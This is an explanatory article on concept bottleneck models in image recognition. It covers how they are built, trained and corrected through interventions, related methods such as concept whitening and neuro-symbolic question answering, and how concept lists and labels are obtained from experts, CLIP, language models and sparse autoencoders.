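# Constraining Neural Networks to Human Concepts: How It Is Done and What Is Lost

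## What would it mean for a network to reason over colour, shape and texture?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that must describe its input in terms chosen by people before it gives an answer. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM first estimates whether the wings are black, whether the belly is red and whether the back has stripes, then names the species from those estimates alone. An ordinary network also forms an intermediate description of the photograph, but its terms come from training rather than from people. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that named these networks, begins with a radiologist who grades arthritis in knees with the help of a network. She might want to ask whether the network found the joint space too narrow, or to tell it that the x-ray shows a bone spur and see whether the grade changes. She can do neither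 with an ordinary network.

### Units, layers and learned representations

A neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In an image network, the first layer receives pixel values and the last gives one number for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many labelled examples, in whichever direction makes the final answers less wrong. Because training measures error only in the final answers, the layers in between can encode anything that helps reduce it. The information they learn to encode is the network's learned representation.

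Some of what a network detects is familiar. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours spent looking at single units, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Some units in its early layers respond to edges, and others to curves at one particular angle. Later layers have units for floppy ears and for wheels, and the weights show how a car detector uses the detectors for wheels and windows. Other early units respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and blur on the other. This is a sensible cue to the outline of an object in front of an out-of-focus background, and it is easy to grasp once pointed out. But it has no everyday name, and hardly anyone listing visual properties would have thought to include it.

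Other units, which researchers call polysemantic, do not match any single concept. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three share some subtle visual property and concluded that they do not; the unit separately detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes tests of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on pictures of simple coloured shapes. One unit responded to circles, squares, pink and red, but only weakly to triangles or blue objects, so an observer cannot tell from a high activation whether a shape or a colour caused it.

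Some units in image classifiers respond to a single feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout, while polysemantic units respond to several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains polysemantic units by the fact that a network has more features to represent than it has units. Since most features are absent from most images, the network can store several features in overlapping groups of units, with some interference when two appear together. This arrangement, known as superposition, occurs in small networks trained on artificial data. It is the leading explanation of polysemanticity, though it is disputed. Polysemanticity makes the connections between units hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

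People do find single units hard to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 481 participants, comparing single units and directions in two image networks. The directions were weighted combinations of many units, extracted by a separate algorithm. Participants looked at the images with the highest activations and had to find a common pattern and recognise it in new images. They did this more reliably for directions than for units, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Still, it would be too strong to call single units unreadable in general. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's units work about as well for tracing a computation compactly as features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for untangling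 units. The argument for CBMs depends only on the weaker claim that ordinary training does nothing to make a unit or direction correspond to a word.

### Two projects

One approach is to search a trained network for human concepts. For example, a researcher collects images with and without stripes, records the activations in some layer, and fits a small classifier, or probe, that tells the two groups apart. The other approach is to build the network so that every prediction uses named concepts. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are the main example. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual terms, post-hoc for the first approach and ante-hoc for the second.

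A probe may fail to find a concept because the network never learned it in a form the probe can detect. Koh and colleagues tested probes on an ordinary network trained to recognise birds. Probes for attributes such as wing colour were wrong 9.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the concept predictions of CBMs. A typical attribute in their data is present in about one case in ten, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would have made roughly as many mistakes as theirs did. Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept, since a layer can contain information that doesn't contribute to the answer.

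Building concepts into a network also has a drawback. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a CBM cannot be used to discover new features, because people fix its concepts in advance. They consider CBMs suitable when the concepts of interest are known, and less so when the concern is an unforeseen failure. They also distinguish CBMs, which constrain what a network's features mean, from networks with a purely structural constraint, such as a rule that only a few units may be active at once. A structural constraint makes a network easier to decompose but leaves it free to form its own features.

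In the tutorial *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga ask how to build networks that reason with representations people can interpret. One of their conditions is that "red" should mean the same for the model as it does for a person. This condition is demanding, because labelling a unit "red" does not give it that meaning.

### The concept bottleneck

In this literature, a concept is a property with a human name, such as "red", "round", "striped" or "has wheels", that an input can have fully, partly or not at all. Kůr and colleagues define it formally as a function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. This definition doesn't require a human name, so the unit for cats and cars would also satisfy it if its activations were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In practice, the name comes from examples that people have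 labelled.

A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder, *g*, turns the raw input *x* into a list of concept scores, one number for each of *k* concepts. The label predictor, *f*, turns that list into the answer *y*. The whole network is then

y = f(g(x)).

Suppose a CBM uses three concepts, red, round and striped, to tell beach balls from tomatoes. Given a photograph of an object that looks red, round and striped, its concept encoder produces the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The label predictor then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each label. The sum for "beach ball" is twice round plus twice striped, or 3.4. The sum for "tomato" is twice red plus twice round minus three times striped, or 1.2, so the model answers "beach ball". Now suppose a person notices that the stripes are the shadow of a window blind. She sets the score for striped to 0 and has the sums recomputed. "Beach ball"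 drops to 1.8 and "tomato" rises to 3.6, so the answer changes to "tomato" for a reason she can state. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

The restriction also prevents the network from distinguishing objects that have the same concept scores. A striped beach ball and a striped Christmas bauble may get the same three scores, and the network must then give them the same answer, however different their pixels are. A fourth concept for texture, such as "glossy", would separate that pair, but another pair of different objects would still share all four scores.

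All this depends on the label predictor receiving only the concept scores. Koh and colleagues distinguish CBMs from two similar arrangements. In one, a network predicts concepts and the answer side by side from the same internal layers, so changing a concept prediction doesn't change the answer. In the other, the label predictor receives both the concept scores and the raw input. Correcting a score then has some effect, but the input can still influence the answer through a side channel that isn't labelled with human concepts. Papers also differ on what counts as a score. Kůr and colleagues reserve the name CBM for networks that pass numbers between 0 and 1 to the label predictor, while several networks in Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper pass the unbounded numbers from which a fixed function computes those probabilities.

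"Reasoning over colour, shape and texture" is therefore a fair description of one step, predicting the label from the concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird model does this with a single layer of weighted sums, much as in the example above. Its concept encoder is Inception-v3, an ordinary large image network whose internal units could be as polysemantic as any others. Only one layer of the CBM has a separate unit for each concept, such as red or striped.

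### From attribute classifiers to bottlenecks

The idea was in use before it was named. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 small classifiers, each for one nameable trait, such as eyeglasses, grey hair or a round face. A final classifier compared the two photographs' scores. On a standard collection of news photographs, the system was right for 83.62 per cent of pairs, better than any earlier published system, though people managed 99.20 per cent. Kumar and his colleagues noted that many cues to a person's identity cannot be put into words, or at least not concisely, so they added "similes", classifiers that judge how closely a nose or a mouth resembles that of a particular reference person. Using both kinds together raised accuracy to 85.29 per cent, a gain about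 as large as the variation between test runs.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used named attributes to recognise animals for which their program had no training pictures. The program learned attributes such as shape and colour from pictures of other animals, then identified a new animal using a list of the attributes people associate with it in place of training pictures. The dataset had more than 30,000 images, 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes.

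Neither system was an end-to-end neural network, in which every step from pixels to answer is trained together. Such networks soon became more accurate than these systems. According to Koh and colleagues, this led to the belief that one must choose between accuracy and an explanation in human concepts. Attribute methods remained in use mainly for tasks with very few training examples. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) also identifies a more practical obstacle, which is that somebody had to label every image with its concepts.

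Around 2018, researchers began using concept layers again, this time inside deep networks and for particular tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease or answering questions about pictures. The 2020 paper generalised the method to almost any end-to-end network. One layer is resized to have one unit per concept, and training adds a penalty whenever a unit's output differs from the human label. On knee x-rays and bird photographs, the results were close enough to those of unrestricted networks to reopen the question.

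### The bird photographs

Much of the evidence about CBMs comes from one collection of bird photographs, CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the photo-sharing site Flickr, about 60 for most species. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, filtered the photographs and labelled their attributes. The vocabulary follows an online tool for identifying birds. It has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the body. Identifying the species is hard because many sparrows look alike even to expert birdwatchers. In 2011 the baseline program got 10.3 per cent of the uncropped photographs right. In 2020 the unrestricted network that Koh and colleagues trained for comparison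 got 82.5 per cent.

The attribute labels are noisy. Each came from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and what one worker called a red belly another called rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112. Later studies usually adopt this reduced version.

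The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also makes the labels describe the species rather than the individual bird in the image. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch still counts as black-winged, and males, females and young birds share one description even where their plumage differs. Because the species now determines all 112 values, a network could in principle get the concepts right by recognising the species first, whereas a CBM is meant to predict the species from the concepts. For the knee x-rays in the same paper, radiologists graded each image individually, so two knees with the same severity can have different concept labels.

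CUB has another weakness as a test. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) warn on the dataset's web page, *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, that its pictures overlap with those in ImageNet, the large image collection on which many networks are first trained, including the bird networks of the 2020 paper. Some test photographs may therefore have been in those networks' training data, whether or not the networks had a concept layer.

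### Three questions

It is simple to build a network with a unit labelled "red". Showing that the unit responds to redness, and that the network's answer depends on it, takes separate evidence. Errors in the CUB dataset's labels make that evidence harder to get.

A network restricted to a list of human concepts loses some accuracy, and that loss is easy to measure on a given test. It also misses things that an unrestricted network would have learned but that are not on the list, such as how to detect blur beside fine detail, or the resemblances that Kumar's group could express only by pointing to another face.

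Once the scores are computed, the label predictor may be just a weighted sum over named variables, which looks more like ordinary statistics than a neural network. It also resembles a graphical model, a probability distribution drawn as a graph of variables and their dependences. The animal classifier of 2009 was already set out this way. But nearly all the computation happens in the concept encoder, before any named variable appears.

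## How is a concept bottleneck built, trained and corrected?

Almost any layered network can become a CBM. Koh and colleagues resize a layer near the end to *k* units, one for each concept, and add a concept term to the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The layers up to and including the resized one form the concept encoder, and the layers after it form the label predictor. Training requires images that people have labelled with both concepts and answers. After training, the network can process a new image without concept labels because the encoder computes the concept scores.

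For the knee x-rays in the 2020 paper, the encoder is ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. It outputs ten numbers for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A small network with two hidden layers of 50 units then predicts the severity of the arthritis from these numbers. The bird model predicts the species from its 112 concept scores with no hidden layers in between.

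### One prediction and one correction

Suppose a CBM has to decide whether a photograph shows a tomato, using the concepts red, round and striped. Its label predictor computes

P(tomato) = σ(2·red + 2·round − 3·striped − 2.5).

The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), maps any number *z*, called the logit, to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5. The constant 2.5 sets how much evidence a "yes" requires. For example, a fully red, fully round object without stripes has a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82.

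For one photograph, the encoder gives scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for round and 0.7 for striped. Red adds 1.8 to the logit and round adds 1.6, while striped subtracts 2.1 and the constant subtracts 2.5. The logit is therefore −1.2, and the probability of a tomato is 0.23. A person looking at the photograph notices that the stripes belong to the tablecloth and changes the striped score to 0. The logit is now 1.8 + 1.6 − 2.5 = 0.9, and the probability rises to 0.71. The correction raises the logit by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, the size of the striped weight times the change in the score. Changing red from 0.9 to 1 instead would have raised the logit by only 0.2.

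A person can also correct several scores at once, and the label predictor then works from a mixture of corrected and predicted values. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares rules for choosing which concept to correct first. One simple rule is to start with the score nearest to 0.5, where the encoder is least certain. In the tomato example, that is the score for "striped".

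The encoder does not run again after a correction, so related scores stay as they were. If the tomato model also had a concept "plain-coloured" with a score of 0.3, lowering the stripes score would not raise it. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues therefore correct related attributes together, so supplying the true wing colour sets every wing-colour score at once.

Hidden concepts cause a different problem. When a bird's wings are out of sight, people commonly enter 0 for every wing colour. Shin and colleagues tried this on bird photographs for which the encoder already had every concept right, so correction should have changed nothing, but the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting value. The label predictor treats a 0 for black wings as "not black", and it has no way to represent "not visible".

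An intervention changes only a value in the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Entering the true value for swelling can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not change the arthritis.

### The joint loss

Training has to fit both the concepts and the answer. The task loss measures how far the predicted answer is from the right one, and the concept loss measures how far each concept score is from its correct value. For yes-or-no concepts, the usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct value. If stripes are present, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Because most bird attributes are absent from most photographs, Koh and colleagues gave extra weight to the attributes that are present.

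Joint training minimises the sum

L = Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ],

where *i* runs over the training images, *j* over the concepts, and cᵢⱼ is the human label for concept *j* in image *i*. The number λ, which the developer chooses, sets the price of a concept error relative to an error in the answer. At λ = 0 the model is an unrestricted network that happens to have a layer of *k* units, and nothing ties those units to their names. As λ grows, the concept labels determine more and more of what the encoder learns.

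The task loss and the concept loss can push a score in opposite directions. Suppose a training photograph shows a tomato that really is striped, and the model gives it the scores from the example, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A lower striped score would bring the model closer to the correct answer, "tomato", so the task loss falls as the striped score goes down, at a rate of about 2.3 per unit at these scores. The photograph is labelled as striped, so the concept loss falls as the score goes up, at a rate of about 1.4 times λ. With λ = 1 the task loss has the larger effect, and the training step lowers the striped score even though the tomato is striped. With λ = 2 the step raises it. Over many images, steps like the first can make a concept score stop matching the concept it is named after. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the same risk at small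 λ, that the classifier shapes the concept detectors more than the concept labels do.

The same paper points out that strict enforcement with a large λ passes annotation errors on to the encoder. A large λ also does not remove accidental cues. If wings always appear against a blue background in the training images, an encoder can use the blue as evidence of wings and still match every label.

Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy among models that still predicted concepts well, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The gap is smaller than it looks because the formula sums the losses of all the concepts, so the 112 bird concepts at 0.01 each have a combined weight of about 1.1. The ten knee concepts at 0.01 would have a combined weight of only 0.1. When Koh's group trained a knee model with λ at 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones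 made its grades slightly worse.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Joint training is one of three schemes in the 2020 paper. In independent training, the encoder learns from images and concept labels, while the label predictor learns separately from concept labels and answers. The label predictor therefore trains on true concept values but receives predicted ones when the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way, and the label predictor then learns from the finished encoder's predictions. Joint training fits both parts together with the loss above, and it is the only scheme in which an error in the answer can alter the encoder. Very large values of λ bring it close to sequential training.

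These differences affect what happens when a person corrects a score. For example, an encoder's scores for "striped" might be too close together, at about 0.6 for striped objects and 0.2 for plain ones. An independently trained label predictor has learned from labels of 1 and 0, and its weight of −3 lowers the logit by 3 when stripes are present. A sequentially trained one needs a weight of −7.5 to produce the same drop from a difference of 0.4. If a plain object wrongly receives a score of 0.6 and a person changes it to 0, the sequential model's logit rises by 4.5 instead of the intended 3. The independent model was trained on labels of 0 and 1, so the corrected score is a value it has seen before. When nobody intervenes, however, real stripes score 0.6 and lower its logit by only 1.8 instead of 3.

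Koh and colleagues found this pattern on the knee x-rays. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once true values had replaced all ten predictions. Shin and colleagues also found corrections generally most effective after independent training, and give the same explanation. Another way to avoid the mismatch is to include corrections in training. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept as a vector, do this by randomly replacing predicted scores with true ones during training, according to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025).

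Developers disagree on which training scheme to use. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses joint training, which consistently gave better results in its experiments than the other two schemes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) builds on sequential training as a compromise, because the label predictor learns from the same kind of scores it will later receive and the answer cannot influence the encoder. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) compared the two directly and found that joint training was substantially more accurate, while sequential training produced scores that better matched the named attributes. Randomly corrupting half the concepts nearly destroyed the sequential model's accuracy but barely affected the joint model's, a sign of leakage in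 the joint model.

### Probabilities, logits and hard values

The encoder computes a logit for each concept, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. The label predictor can take the logits, the probabilities, or hard values of 0 or 1 as input. To get hard values, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies a threshold to each independent concept. When concepts are mutually exclusive, as different colours of one wing might be, it sets the most probable one to 1 and the rest to 0. Another method randomly sets each concept to 0 or 1 according to its probability, repeats this several times, and averages the resulting predictions. Shin and colleagues used five draws.

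With the tomato weights unchanged, the choice makes a visible difference. The last row gives the average that very many draws would approach.

| Input to the label predictor | P(tomato) before the correction | P(tomato) after setting striped to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Hard values (1, 1, 1) | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Random hard values, averaged | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Hard values turn scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both into 1, which discards the encoder's uncertainty and leaves little room for information beyond whether the concept is present. Logits leave the most room. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, a difference that a label predictor can easily use. Hard values also fit badly with joint training, because a small change in the encoder usually changes nothing after the threshold, so training has no direction in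 which to improve the encoder. Parisini and colleagues therefore use "hard CBM" to mean a model with binary concepts and independent training.

In their sequential and joint models for the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues fed the concept logits to the label predictor. This complicates correction because a logit of 0 means a probability of one half, so entering 0 for an absent concept would express complete uncertainty. They instead entered the 5th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "absent" and the 95th for "present". If the 5th percentile is −4, an absent concept gets a probability of about 0.02. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are arbitrary. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections but was less accurate before them. They suspect it was less accurate because the sigmoid makes training harder. The 2025 anomaly detector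 still uses logits and the same two percentiles.

### Concept whitening

Concepts can also enter a network without narrowing it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, leave a layer at its full width and change its coordinate system. A layer with *d* units describes every image as a point in a space with *d* axes. To line some of these axes up with concepts such as "airplane" or "bed", concept whitening replaces the layer's activations *h* with

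z = QᵀW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and the whitening matrix *W* rescales and mixes the units so that each new axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. Rotating whitened data leaves it whitened, so Chen and colleagues can use the rotation *Q* to assign concepts to axes. They collect example images for each concept and look for the rotation that gives the examples of concept *j* the highest average value along axis *j*.

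Training alternates between the two aims. Most steps improve the network's answers with *Q* held fixed, and after every 20 batches of images a separate step adjusts only *Q*, using the concept examples. These examples can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise kinds of places, using objects cropped from another image collection as concept examples. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original networks'.

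An axis responds to different properties depending on its depth in the network. At the 16th layer of one network, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis all showed airplanes. At the second layer, they showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. Chen and colleagues interpret this as showing how the network builds up a concept from simpler properties. Axis labels can also mislead, since the early "airplane" axis responded to a colour scheme.

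Whitening constrains the directions of the named axes and the correlations among all axes, named and unnamed. The later layers still receive the unnamed axes, so changing the value on the "airplane" axis would leave plenty of other evidence about airplanes in place. Chen and colleagues say that their method does not force the network to learn concepts as an intermediate step. The ban on correlation also limits how well the axes can represent concepts that occur together. If beds and pillows usually appear together in the training images, two uncorrelated axes cannot both follow them exactly. The technique is still in use. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to a network that classifies crystalline materials.

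### Programs over recognised objects

A simple list of concept scores describes an image as a whole. If "red" and "cube" are both present, the list does not show whether the cube is red or how many cubes there are. Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs, handle such questions by describing each object separately. Their standard test is CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in colour, material and size. Each scene comes with questions about the objects' attributes, number and positions.

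*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) divides the task of answering questions about images among three components. One set of neural networks finds the objects and fills in a table of their shape, size, colour, material and position. Another network translates the question into a program. For "How many red metal things are there?" the program would select the red objects, then the metal ones among them, and count those. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the table. The scene networks learned from 4,000 labelled images. The question network learned first from 270 questions paired with programs, then by trial and error from whether the resulting answers were right. The system answered 99.8 per cent of CLEVR's questions correctly. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses a version of this design that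 turns each object into a logical fact, such as that a small green rubber cube is at a given position, and derives the answer with logical rules.

This is a tighter constraint than a CBM's, since people write the individual operations and training cannot alter them. The system can still misidentify objects, however. In a variant of CLEVR, the training cubes are only grey, blue, brown or yellow and the cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan, and a second set of scenes swaps the colours. Yi and colleagues' system scored 99.8 per cent on the first set and 63.9 per cent on the second. Its attribute network had learned to infer shape from colour, so it could enter a red cube in the table as a cylinder, and the program then applied the correct operations to the wrong entry. When Yi and colleagues gave the shape network grey-scale images instead, accuracy on the second set rose to 98.4 per cent.

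Training does not always require labels for every attribute. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) trained a similar system using only images with questions and answers, apart from an object detector already trained to draw boxes around objects. Each concept, such as "cube", is a vector, and an object counts as a cube to the degree that its shape vector points in the same direction. The program uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, so filtering for red gives each object a probability of belonging to the red set. Training can therefore trace an error in the answer back through the program and adjust the concepts. The system started with easy questions about single objects and learned to classify colour, material, shape and size with about 99 per cent accuracy.

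That success depends on the questions. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so a network that learns only from correct stopping decisions may let "red light" respond to pedestrians as well. This doesn't affect its decisions in training, but the fault appears when the concepts are used in a new rule, such as one that lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light if nobody is on the road. In CLEVR, many questions ask directly for a colour or a shape, so such confusions lead to wrong answers during training. Marconato and colleagues call these confusions reasoning shortcuts and say they are hard to detect or prevent without concept labels.

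### The concept encoder

The bird model's label predictor has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, while its encoder, Inception-v3, has more than 20 million. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) defines a CBM as having a linear label predictor. The 2020 knee model would not qualify, because its ten scores pass through two hidden layers before they become a grade. Koh and colleagues also tried a linear predictor for the knee model, but corrections helped it less, and they could not explain why.

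*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, uses the term "selective interpretability" for a model that is transparent only from the concept layer onwards. The concept loss constrains only the encoder's output. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that even this constraint is loose, because a unit that predicts its concept well may also encode other information. It proposes an extra penalty on any information in the unit that the concept does not account for.

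Knab and colleagues still see a practical benefit in the division, because a developer can tell whether a wrong answer came from a wrong concept score or from how the label predictor weighed correct scores. For the tomato, the error came from the striped score. The encoder is an ordinary network, so the three concepts don't help explain whether it gave that score of 0.7 because of the tablecloth or something else in the picture.

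## Who chooses the concepts, and where do their labels come from?

All the training schemes described so far start from images already labelled with concepts, and for most tasks no such images exist. Knab and colleagues divide the work of supplying these labels into choosing and defining the concepts, and detecting them in the data. Detection requires a judgement on every concept in every training image, which came to about 3.7 million yes-or-no values for the bird photographs.

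An expert's list uses terms that the people reading the explanations already understand. Dermatologists look for a "blue-whitish veil" as a sign of melanoma, so they know how to check a model that reports one. But the list may omit something the task depends on, or include something a network can't learn from the available images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons why CBMs perform worse than unrestricted networks. Since 2022, researchers have used other networks, first to do the labelling and then to write the list itself.

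### Lists from databases and language models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that somebody has already trained. They keep its weights fixed and take the activations just before its final layer, so that each image becomes a list of numbers *e*, its embedding. For each concept they fit a linear probe to 50 pairs of images with and without it, which can come from a different dataset. The direction *c* perpendicular to the probe's boundary represents the concept. An image's concept score measures how far its embedding extends in that direction:

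score = (e · c) / (c · c).

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A linear label predictor then learns to predict the answer from the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Koh and colleagues had objected that finding a concept's direction in a finished network does not let a person correct just that concept. A post-hoc CBM does allow this, because its label predictor receives only the scores.

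If the trained network is CLIP, no example images are needed. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The text embedding of "stripes" can therefore serve as *c*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concept names from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that a cat has whiskers. They caution that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil.

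They also offer a version for tasks where the concept list falls short, which adds a second linear function, computed from the whole embedding, to the label predictor's output. This side channel raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, from 52 to 68 per cent, close to the original network's 70. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck. The reduction is considerable here, since 16 points of accuracy came from information not tied to any named concept.

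Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the human from both the list and the labels. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3, an early large language model, lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deletes long names, names too close to a class or to each other, and concepts that get low CLIP scores even on their best-matching training images.
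2. CLIP scores every remaining concept against every training image.
3. A linear layer on top of the trained network learns to produce scores that rise and fall across the images as CLIP's do. Concepts that it cannot match well are dropped.
4. A label predictor learns the answer from these scores, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this method to build the first CBM for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts. Each training run took at most about 20 hours on one graphics processor. The method's weakness is that GPT-3 lists concepts from the class names without using the images. De Santis and colleagues found that language models proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for photographs of skin lesions.

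A later system, VLG-CBM, replaced CLIP's scores with an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. To save work, it checked each concept only in images of the classes for which the language model had proposed it. When De Santis and colleagues replaced its concept names with nonsense such as "bird pizza", it still came close to an unrestricted network's accuracy on the bird photographs, using only one or two concepts per prediction. A concept that can be marked present only in pictures of one species is in effect a second label for that species. When the researchers had the detector check every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and nonsense names.

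### Lists from the network itself

The third source is the learned representation of a trained network. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first separate these with a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Here the input is the list of activations *a* from one layer of the network under study. The sparse autoencoder turns it into a hidden list *h* and then rebuilds the activations as *â*:

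h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E), â = W_D h + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |hⱼ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active hidden unit, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each image's activations from a few of them. Suppose one unit of the original network responds both to cats and to the fronts of cars. Few pictures contain both, so having one hidden unit for cats and another for cars keeps fewer units active than using a mixture of units every time. De Santis and colleagues trained a network on birds, and its autoencoder had 512 hidden units, about eight of which were active for a typical photograph. With the rebuilt activations, the network kept 98 per cent of its accuracy.

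The hidden units come without names, and some autoencoders have more than 100,000 units, too many to name by hand (*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, 2026). *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which built an early CBM from such units, named each unit with the word whose CLIP text embedding was closest. It also warned that sparsity does not guarantee that units match human concepts. When De Santis and colleagues applied this method to a photograph of a great grey shrike, the top five concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea", and the model predicted the wrong species.

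De Santis and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and MIT, use GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, to describe each hidden unit. They give it ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it, half of them chosen to look similar. The model returns a short description, which may not include class names. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) names its units in a similar way, then has a language model score them and discards those that score poorly.

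De Santis and colleagues go on to treat each description as a guess. GPT-4.1 marks the described concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, 25 at a time, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. The hidden units themselves do not appear in the finished model. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept. On the bird photographs, the sources compare as follows:

| Source | Concepts | Labels | Typical fault |
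|---|---|---|---|
| Bird guide and annotators | 312 | About 3.7 million human judgements | Expensive, and limited to what somebody thought to list |
| Post-hoc CBM | 112 | 50 pairs of example images per concept | Examples may look unlike the images of the task |
| Label-free CBM | 211 | CLIP scores, no human labels | Concepts the images can't show, and wrong scores |
| De Santis and colleagues | 278 | GPT-4.1, about $45 in all | The name may not fit what the hidden unit detects |

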